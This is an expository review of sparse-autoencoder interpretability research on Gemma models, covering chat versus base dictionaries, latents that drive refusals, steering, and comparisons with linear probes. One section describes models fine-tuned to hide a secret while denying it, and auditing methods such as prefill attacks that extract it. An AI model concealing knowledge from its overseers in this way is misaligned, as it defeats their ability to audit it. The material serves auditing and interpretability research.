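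This makes the low delta loss in the Gemma Scope test less reassuring. The largest differences between base and chat models are on markers and opening words, which are a small share of a long response and barely affect the average. A researcher who wants to use a base SAE to study refusals should measure its accuracy on those tokens separately.

Many of the new latents concern subjects that safety researchers care about. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Others respond to stereotypes, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-instructions direction to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the model said it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home. With the stereotypes direction, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases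 it then explained how to make cheese, so the latents can trigger the start of a refusal without preventing the model from answering.

Base SAEs can still be useful for studying refusals. A base SAE may approximate a direction that chat training adds by combining existing latents, and chat training can also use existing features in new ways. For example, latents from base SAEs that track whether a model recognises a name also affect whether its chat version declines to answer, as the next section explains. But when a search of a base SAE finds no latent for some chat behaviour, the reason may be that the behaviour came with chat training.

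Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct held at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part they did reconstruct. The causal tests and the cheese example also come from the middle layer of one small model.

### Narrow fine-tuning is easier to detect

For some kinds of fine-tuning, researchers can find out what changed without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

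The averages were surprisingly easy to interpret. For a Gemma 3 1B model trained on the baking documents, the top result from converting the average difference into words was "Culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The researchers then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained for. With the activation differences and five test prompts, it identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. Without the differences, it identified only 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

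Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so the shortcut can't replace chat dictionaries. Narrow training probably leaves traces because all the documents in the training set have something in common, which the model learns to represent all the time, even on unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary web text weakened the traces substantially, and in some models it also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to create.

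Researchers often test interpretability tools on narrowly trained models because the right answer is known, but a tool that finds a hidden purpose in such a model may be picking up an unusually strong signal. In one comparison, researchers subtracted the base model's activations, instead of the chat model's, from those of the narrowly trained model. The trace of the narrow training was still readable, even though the difference also included everything that chat training had changed. Success on such models is therefore weak evidence that a tool would detect a subtler change in a normal chat model.

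### Chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained on chat models, so researchers no longer have to use ones trained on the base model. Google DeepMind also trained them on better data than the earlier chat SAEs. It took user prompts from the public collections OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M and had the matching Gemma model write the responses, so the dictionaries could learn from the chat markers, opening words and refusals in real responses.

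Fine-tuning the base SAEs on this data, much as in the Mistral test, makes training converge faster and lets researchers compare each chat latent with the base latent it came from. A latent that has barely changed probably represents a concept that survived chat training, while one that has changed a lot may now represent something that chat training introduced.

The same choice could hide new features, because a dictionary that starts with a full set of base latents has to repurpose some of them to represent anything new, and training may settle before it does. The team uses the earlier transfer results to argue that only a small share of latents usually need replacing. But those results cover reconstruction and loss on other models, and the rare features that matter for safety barely affect either.

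Google DeepMind's technical paper doesn't report how much the extra training helped. Its evaluations mostly use text like the pre-training data, and it doesn't compare base and chat dictionaries on the same conversations. Both sets of dictionaries are public, so outside researchers can make that comparison, ideally with separate scores for the chat markers and the first few tokens of each response. A later section covers a related test that compared SAEs trained on chat data with linear probes for detecting harmful requests.

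## What researchers found with Gemma Scope

When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, it credited the first release with enabling research on hallucination, on models that keep secrets, and on training safer models. The hallucination study is the most complete of these. It identifies two latents, links them to a change in the model's answers, and then looks for the mechanism behind that change.

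### Latents for known and unknown names

When users ask a language model about a person or film it has no facts about, it either makes something up or declines to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied what determines which it does. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest.

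They then ran the base models' SAEs on the last token of each name and compared how often each latent was active on known and unknown names. The difference is the latent's separation score, so a latent active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.8. To find latents that work for all four types of name, they ranked latents by their lowest score across the types. A latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 ranks below one with 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile.

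The best latents were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the top "known" latent activates on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top "unknown" latent activates on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

As a check, the researchers tested the latents on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In the 2B model, the unknown latent was active on 53% of them and the known latent on 6%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown latent missed nearly half of the songs. Some new songs may share a title with an older one, which would explain some of the misses.

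The latents might only track how predictable a token is, since famous names are easier to predict than obscure ones. Ferrando and colleagues rule this out because they found negligible correlations between latent activation and token probability (0.067 for the known latent in the 2B model and zero for the unknown one). This evidence is convincing for the unknown latent but less so for the known one, because a latent that is active on only 0.6% of tokens can hardly correlate strongly with something that varies across all of them. If we treat the known latent as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that its tokens are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest.

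### From the latent to the answer

The evidence so far is only a correlation in the base model. To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the 2B chat model, which Google had trained to decline questions it can't answer. They added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn.

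One of their examples is the question of where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. The model doesn't know him, but without steering it answers anyway. These are some of its replies as the researchers increased the steering strength:

| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | He was born in Germany |
| 200 | It has no access to real-time information, including birthplaces |
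| 400 | It couldn't find any information about a player of that name |
| 500 | It believes the question is about Leo Barnhorst, "a professional soccer player" |
| 700 | It asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 1,100 | It links a "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |

At a steering strength of 200, the model refuses to answer instead of inventing a birthplace. But at 500 it makes up a profession, and by 1,100 its reply is close to nonsense. In the main test, the researchers used strengths between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the activation they were changing. The comparison with other directions matters because this is such a drastic intervention.

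In the main test, the researchers asked 100 questions about unknown names and counted standard refusal phrases in the replies. The unsteered model refused some of the questions. Steering with the unknown latent raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name, while steering with the known latent lowered them slightly. As a control, the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. In single examples, the unknown latent made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, and the known latent made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, an athlete who doesn't exist.

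As the first section explained, steering shows only that adding a direction can produce a behaviour. To find out whether the model relies on the direction in normal use, Ferrando and colleagues removed it from the weights. They changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

Here d is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1. If d were (0, 0, 1) and a layer was about to add (1, 2, 3), the modified layer would add (1, 2, 0). No part of the model can then add anything along that direction. After this change, the 2B chat model refused far less often. This is stronger evidence than the steering result because it doesn't involve adding an oversized vector. But the random latents were a control only for steering, so we don't know how much removing an arbitrary direction would reduce refusals.

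### The step in between

The same study also traced how the latents have their effect, mostly with methods that don't need an SAE. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how much the prediction changes. Here the first prompt contained a known name and the second an unknown one. The results suggest that early attention heads gather the whole name at its last token, then later heads read facts from that token and pass them to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of the later heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams.

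These later heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown latent reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known latent increased it. The researchers compared each latent with ten random ones, using 100 prompts. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the change in attention was significantly larger:

| Model | Known latent | Unknown latent |
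|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The explanation fits the 2B model, where the unknown latent reduces attention in the heads that fetch facts and the model declines to answer. In the 9B model, the top unknown latent barely affects attention, although the second-ranked one does (9 of 10). The experiments don't test whether lower attention causes the refusals, and the same latent could cause each separately.

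The effects on refusals were weaker in the 9B model too. The researchers also studied Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from Llama Scope. There, the unknown latent again raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but the known latent didn't reduce them.

The paper's other well-known result comes from an SAE that someone outside Google trained on the first-generation Gemma 2B, not from Gemma Scope. The researchers looked for latents that predict a wrong answer just before the chat model gives it. Given one wrong and one correct answer, the best latent was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On ordinary text, it is active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that a fire's cause is still under investigation.

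The SAEs supplied two candidate directions that nobody had designed by hand, and these worked on a chat model even though the SAEs weren't trained on one. But the researchers had labels for known and unknown names, which are enough to train a linear probe, and they didn't compare the latents with such a probe. So the study shows that the directions affect the model's behavior, but not whether an SAE was necessary to find them.

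### Extracting secrets that a model was trained to hide

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods. They fine-tuned models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it, then measured how often a second model, the auditor, could guess it. Two of the three kinds of model were versions of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. One gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never says it. The other has two versions, one that answers as if the user were a woman and one that answers as if the user were a man. Both claim not to know the user's gender.

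The auditor was a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model, usually with extra information from a method under test, and made one guess. Some exchanges used ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint, and others used direct prompts meant to make the model reveal the secret.

The SAE method had to choose a few informative latents from the many that were active, so Cywiński and colleagues scored each latent by multiplying its average activation on selected tokens by the logarithm of 1 ÷ its frequency. A latent with an average activation of 10 that is active on 0.1% of all text scores 10 × 6.9 = 69. One with an average activation of 20 that is active on 20% of text scores 20 × 1.6 = 32. The auditor then saw either Neuronpedia's descriptions of the top latents or the tokens closest to their directions.

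Two rival methods also read the activations but need no SAE. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a middle layer and lists the tokens the model would predict from that layer. Token similarity lists the tokens whose input vectors are closest to the activation. Two further methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and lets the model continue. In the second method, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply.

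These are the auditor's success rates on the Gemma models:

| Information for the auditor | Word, ordinary prompts | Word, direct prompts | Gender, ordinary prompts | Gender, direct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 42% | 1% | 52% | 50% |
| Logit lens | 84% | 4% | 68% | 66% |
| Token similarity | 85% | 3% | 56% | 58% |
| SAE, closest tokens | 85% | 3% | 58% | 61% |
| SAE, descriptions | 62% | 1% | 85% | 87% |
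| Prefill attack | – | 4% | – | 95% |
| Continuing the user's turn | – | 7% | – | 98% |

Both simpler ways of reading the activations worked as well as the SAE for finding the secret word. For gender, the SAE descriptions clearly outperformed the other methods that look inside the model, probably because many different tokens hint at gender and a description can sum them up. Token similarity sometimes returned words for both genders, which misled the auditor.

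The researchers ran a good control for these results, taking SAE descriptions in the same way from the model before its secret training. With these, the auditor got the gender right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the trained model's descriptions must have carried information that the training had put there. Google released no chat SAE for the layer used in this test, so the researchers must have used a base-model SAE, as in the hallucination study.

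No method recovered the secret word when researchers asked the model for it directly. In their view, a model can refuse such a question without retrieving the word, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Prefill attacks failed because training had strongly suppressed that specific English word. Asking for it in another language worked notably better.

Prefill attacks beat the SAE on gender without access to activations, but they depend heavily on wording. In a preliminary test of ten openings, success ranged from 45% to 88%, and the researchers used the best one. They also chose the layers for the SAE method by trial. A real auditor couldn't tune either method this way, because the tuning requires models whose secrets are already known. The auditor was also told what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options. Someone checking a new model for hidden knowledge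 would have to notice gender among hundreds of other descriptions without knowing it was important.

In an earlier draft, the methods that read activations looked more effective. The researchers hadn't yet mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, so the models' activations were always biased towards the secret, an artefact of narrow fine-tuning described in the previous section. In the final version, the training data contains ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data.

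The third kind of model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed encoded instructions, and its SAE came from Goodfire. On direct prompts, token similarity scored 52 out of 100, the closest SAE tokens scored 42, and the prefill attack scored 96. So the study's strong result for SAEs comes from one secret in one Gemma model.

### Removing concepts during training

Google DeepMind gives Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning as an example of training safer models. Ferrando and colleagues removed a direction from a finished model, whereas this method removes unwanted directions during fine-tuning to change how the model generalises. Suppose every correct answer in a medical training set is also rude. A model could learn medicine, rudeness or both. Blocking a "rudeness" direction during training gives the model less opportunity to learn to be rude.

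In a method like this, researchers can use an SAE to find candidate directions to block, then test the model after training to see whether they chose the right ones. If a blocked direction carries only part of the concept, the model would still have another way to learn it.

### Circuit studies with transcoders

The hallucination study concerns two latents and some attention heads. Transcoders let researchers map many more steps at once, and several 2026 projects have done this on Gemma. *CodeCircuit* (2026) tests whether attribution graphs can help judge if a language model's code is correct. It runs the 2B chat model of Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope's transcoders and builds graphs for individual steps of a coding task. Each graph covers enough possible next tokens to account for 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten, and keeps at most 8,192 latents. Each graph is stored with a label for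 whether the code was correct.

This is an unusual use of transcoders because nobody has to understand the latents. If correct and incorrect code produce graphs of different shapes, a classifier can learn the difference. But even a useful classifier wouldn't explain why the model makes mistakes. For instance, the graphs could differ because harder tasks activate more latents, and harder tasks also have more wrong answers.

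Google trained the Gemma 2 transcoders only on the base model, so some of the chat model's computation probably ends up in the error nodes. The project also skips prompts longer than 550 characters, or about a dozen lines of code.

Other projects try to make the graphs readable. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to label them. For each latent in a graph of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini receives five texts that activate the latent and the tokens that the latent most promotes or suppresses. This should reduce the problem described earlier with Neuronpedia's labels, which can fit the texts but miss the latent's effect. To keep the graphs manageable, the project prunes them to the nodes that account for 70% of the total influence, or in some experiments only 40%, which leaves out most of the influence on the answer.

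*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies how Gemma 3's 4B chat model handles images. It uses transcoders that the project trained on its own data instead of those from Gemma Scope 2, and it still relies on human experts to turn a pruned graph into a circuit.

Probably none of these methods would have found the mechanism in the hallucination study. An attribution graph treats attention scores as fixed, but the unknown latent seems to act by changing them. A graph for a question about Wilson Brown could show that no facts about him reached the answer, but not that a latent had weakened the attention heads that retrieve such facts.

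### Reasoning and refusal latents in 2026

Gemma Scope 2 lets researchers study behaviour that Gemma 2 hardly shows, such as long step-by-step reasoning. The most relevant study so far, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), tests latents that appear to stand for reasoning in Gemma 3 and other models, and finds that they largely respond to particular words. Such latents are easy to mistake for reasoning features. Worked solutions are full of words like "first" and "therefore", so a latent that responds only to those words will be far more active on worked solutions than on other text.

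*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steers Gemma Scope latents in the 4B and 12B Gemma 3 chat models to make the models reason step by step, using one prompt that encourages such reasoning and one that doesn't. Success would be compatible with the sceptical result, because a latent that makes the model write "Let's work through this" could start a useful chain of reasoning even if it represents only the phrase.

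Refusals in Qwen3 1.7B seem to work in a similar way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies them with Qwen Scope. The direction that separates refusals from wrong answers is a mix of several latents related to style, but only latent 2191 promotes the opening word that carries the causal effect. That word is "As", in English and Chinese, which begins phrases such as "As an AI".

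The same search through all 32,768 latents found no corresponding latent for made-up answers. The strongest candidates were latents for topics, phrasing and formatting. Another dictionary might still contain one for made-up answers.

Ferrando and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, the latent for unknown names had a larger effect than the latent for known names. The unsteered model refused only some questions about unknown names, and boosting the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly. The Qwen study, which presents its result as the reverse of theirs, describes Gemma as refusing by default unless the known-name latent suppresses the refusal. The Gemma results don't support that description.

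### Where SAEs supplied a hypothesis and where they supplied proof

In the studies with the firmest conclusions, researchers used the SAE mainly to form a hypothesis, then confirmed it by other means. Ferrando and colleagues' best evidence is that refusals fell after they removed a direction from the weights, a test they could have run on a direction from any source. In the secrets study, the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the secrets themselves. The SAE comes closest to providing proof in the gender experiment, where its descriptions raised the auditor's accuracy from chance to 87% and the model without the secret gave no such signal. That proves only that the information was present, since nobody tested whether those latents caused the gendered answers.

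A latent can also pass a causal test while its label is still wrong about its effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines how chat models fall into a narrow, stereotyped vocabulary when asked about themselves. In each of three models, including the 2B chat model of Gemma 2, a single latent was responsible. But amplifying Gemma's latent on an unrelated request for a recipe inserted stray words such as "human", "I" and "AI" into the text, without making the recipe introspective. The label correctly described where the latent is active but was a poor guide to what amplifying it does. The experiment used only three prompts of each kind, so it can't show how common this is.

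Researchers can also fool themselves by testing a latent on the data they used to choose it. With 16,000 or more candidates, some will fit any small set of examples by luck. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) guards against this in a study of multiple-choice questions with Gemma Scope 2, on the 1B and 4B chat models of Gemma 3. It trains probes on one set of questions and ranks latents by their weight in each probe. The top latent gets a score equal to the probe's quality on a second set of questions, the third-ranked latent gets half that score, and the seventh-ranked gets one third. Latents gain points if they recur across datasets and lose points if they are active too often or do worse on the second set. The study then intervenes on the selected latents, using a third set of questions that played no part in the selection.

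## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

The studies in the previous section show that latents can help researchers find real properties of a model, but few show that a simpler tool would have failed. A linear probe takes very little compute to train, and a prompt needs no training. Since 2024, several groups, including the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope, have compared SAEs with such tools on tasks with a measurable result.

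Most of the detection tests use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures performance across all thresholds, as AU-PRC does. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2's 9B chat model. A request for something harmful counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

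The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can learn many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training set. A probe that uses only a few latents can learn fewer of these differences. If those latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should also work on prompts from other sources.

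The team used 4,046 examples for training. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and turned some prompts into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples. It drew on other collections and had two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, including repeating the text in capitals.

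The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Single-latent probes couldn't fit even the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Part of the reason is that the SAE discards relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by 0.002 on new prompts of the same kind and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. On the unfamiliar set, the probe went from misranking about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty.

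The original chat SAEs were trained on pre-training documents instead of conversations, so the team also trained SAEs on the chat model's own responses. This closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training the new SAEs from scratch or fine-tuning existing ones gave similar results, and first resetting some latents to random values so they could learn something new made little difference. For this task at least, the result eases the concern that an SAE that starts from base latents has no latents free to learn what chat training adds.

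SAEs may have contributed to the linear probe's success. In an early version of the test, one of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The team noticed that only Alpaca contained questions and removed such formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on unfamiliar data. Also, because the linear probe's score was nearly perfect, an SAE probe could at best have tied with it.

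### Over a hundred other tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of the tests used Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of the 9B base model. The researchers repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

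Each SAE probe was a linear classifier trained on the values of the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks.

With so many methods and datasets, SAEs would win some comparisons by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and uses it on test data. They measured how much the researcher gains from having SAE probes as an extra option. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.93 on one task's validation data and 0.90 on its test data, while logistic regression scores 0.92 and 0.91. The researcher would pick the SAE probe and score 0.01 lower on the test data than with logistic regression.

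With plenty of balanced training data, this researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that they thought would favour SAEs:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the examples.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating it into another language.

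SAE probes did not improve average performance under any of these conditions, and they often performed worse than logistic regression on the changed test data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on a French translation, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would fail in French.

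The results conflicted with a report from Anthropic in October 2024, which found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biology. Anthropic had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. They tried Anthropic's approach on a random selection of their datasets:

| Comparison | Share of tasks won by SAE probes |
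|---|---|
| Both use only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probes use the whole prompt, rivals only the last token | 19.6% |
| Both can use the whole prompt | 8.7% |

The last comparison tested SAEs against a probe with two learned vectors. One sets each token's weight and the other sets its score, and the probe outputs the weighted average of the scores. Anthropic's comparison had instead taken the highest value of each number in the activation across tokens, which works poorly because a single number is rarely meaningful on its own. Most of the SAEs' apparent advantage therefore came from a weak baseline. Two of the researchers describe the same pattern throughout the project in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, and add that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

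SAEs did better in one case with bad labels. A latent from a million-latent SAE seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Three language models checked 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This makes sense because the SAE learned the latent without labels, so it couldn't learn their errors. But the two methods were about equally accurate over the whole test set.

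### Steering and detection on AxBench

These tests cover only detection. *AXBENCH* also tests steering, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2B and 9B chat models of Gemma 2. The concepts come from Neuronpedia's labels, so each already has a latent. For methods that need training, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that contain the concept, and ordinary responses from Gemma served as negatives. Each concept had 144 training examples in total.

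The simplest alternative, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. If the average is (1, 1, 1) without the concept and (1, 1, 4) with it, the concept's direction is (0, 0, 3). LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper as the benchmark, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

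To score steering, a language model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak spots. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero gives zero. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
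| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score comes from choosing latents by their labels. When the researchers instead picked whichever latent best separated the training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But this is barely better than the score of a classifier that only counts words and needs no access to Gemma.

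Better selection of this kind didn't improve steering, and the score fell slightly. Prompting did far better than SAEs, especially on the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07 against 0.14 to 0.19. Steering can still be useful for safety work, since users can get round a prompt with a jailbreak. But difference in means also works on activations, and it beat SAEs with only 144 examples per concept.

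The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than SAEs, because the best direction for detecting a concept can be a bad one for adding it. Suppose a concept raises the first of two numbers in an activation by 1, while unrelated noise shifts both numbers by the same amount. The best probe has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second number, which the concept never does. Difference in means would give (1, 0), since the noise averages out. An SAE has a similar advantage over a probe because it uses separate weights to detect a concept and to add it back.

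### Removing hazardous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make a model forget what it knows about biological weapons by fixing the values of related sparse autoencoder latents. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than existing methods. Removing knowledge requires finding all the directions that represent it while leaving knowledge of ordinary biology intact, and a sparse autoencoder that misses some concepts and splits others seems poorly suited to this.

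SAEs did better at removing a simple concept. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) stopped a model from using regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. With few labelled examples, switching off SAE latents did this better than the alternatives. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche, because an SAE can easily capture the concept of a regular expression.

### Benchmarks for SAEs themselves

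SAEBench, the benchmark of SAE designs, now includes a test based on the bioweapons experiment. This lets researchers check whether new designs are improving at a practical task. But a benchmark that mainly ranks SAEs against each other can't show whether the best one outperforms a probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer SAE designs did better on their own tasks. They compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, including JumpReLU, Matryoshka and two versions of the ReLU SAE, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Sparser SAEs made worse probes, which casts some doubt on the usual practice of training SAEs to be as sparse as possible at a given accuracy.

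Smith and colleagues point out that interpretability scores can also be misleading because they usually give every latent equal weight. Suppose a dictionary has 990 clear latents that score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, along with 10 obscure ones that score 0.1 and are active on every token. The plain average is 0.89. On a typical token, about one clear latent and all 10 obscure ones are active, so the average weighted by frequency is only 0.17. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

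*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more basic reason to distrust the usual measures. In its tests on artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions. We don't know how closely the artificial data resembles Gemma's activations, so the recovery rates may not carry over. But the result makes the low reconstruction errors reported for Gemma Scope weak evidence that its latents match the concepts Gemma uses.

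### Choosing better latents for steering

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the steering tests used the wrong latents, and they proposed an "output score" for finding latents suitable for steering. Their argument is plausible because Neuronpedia's labels can be a poor guide to a latent's effect. AxBench's attempt at better selection had a similar weakness, since it picked latents for detection rather than steering.

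Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested the argument on AxBench with the 9B chat model. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags that people give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each latent and tag, they checked how well the latent's activity in a post predicted the tag. Their measure is a version of F1 in which false positives carry extra weight:

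F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of correctly flagged posts, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight w makes the scores of common and rare tags comparable by treating every tag as if it applied to one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10. A latent with 40 correct flags, 10 false alarms and 10 misses would then have an ordinary F1 of 0.80 but a weighted F1 of 0.42.

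They dropped tags with too few posts and latents with a low output score, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. To steer, they set the latent to a fixed value α on every token and left the rest of the activation unchanged:

new activation = old activation + (α − latent's current value) × latent's direction

They chose α separately for each pair and scored it on instructions they hadn't used to choose it. With these pairs, SAE steering scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, but below prompting. With 100 random Neuronpedia labels, SAE steering scored about as badly as it did in AxBench, so the gain didn't come from a more lenient test.

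Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that AxBench underrated SAEs, but the comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it looks. The LoRA score comes from AxBench, where the concepts were different and probably harder. Prompting improved with the simpler Stack Exchange tags, so LoRA might have improved too. The pairs are also the best 50 from a dictionary of 131,000 latents, so someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept may find no good latent for it, while difference in means only requires examples of the concept.

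The output score raised performance only modestly, so most of the improvement must have come from the new labels and the other changes. Those labels require tagged data, and SAEs were attractive mainly because they didn't need it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it useful mainly for checking what a latent does.

### Finding unknown concepts

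Other defenders accept the negative results but object to the tasks. In nearly all of these tests, researchers were trying to detect, add or remove a concept they already knew and had labelled examples of. Supervised methods are designed for this, so it's unsurprising that they win. SAEs might be more useful for discovering unknown concepts, for which nobody has labelled examples.

A commenter on the March 2025 post compares SAEs to clustering, which is useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but often divides it in unhelpful ways. The commenter expects a supervised method to work better once the first look has suggested a hypothesis. The best-supported findings in the previous section fit this description.

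The tests in this section also offer some support. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would ever have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of texts by people and ChatGPT. A latent that was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

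But Kantamneni and colleagues then made the same discovery without an SAE. They ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile and found that it scored highest on punctuation. SAEs are still more convenient here, because Neuronpedia already has labels for many latents. They can also reveal several independent flaws in a dataset, while a probe combines them into one score. These advantages help more with finding flaws in datasets than with finding hidden properties of a model.

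A related objection is that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from that of the people who wrote the labels. A latent for the model's concept would then score worse than a linear probe but predict the model's behaviour better. Another commenter on the March post suggests testing this by predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human label. That would be a fairer test of whether latents match the model's concepts. However, a company that wants to block harmful requests needs the human concept, and the linear probe's direction for that concept held up on unfamiliar data.

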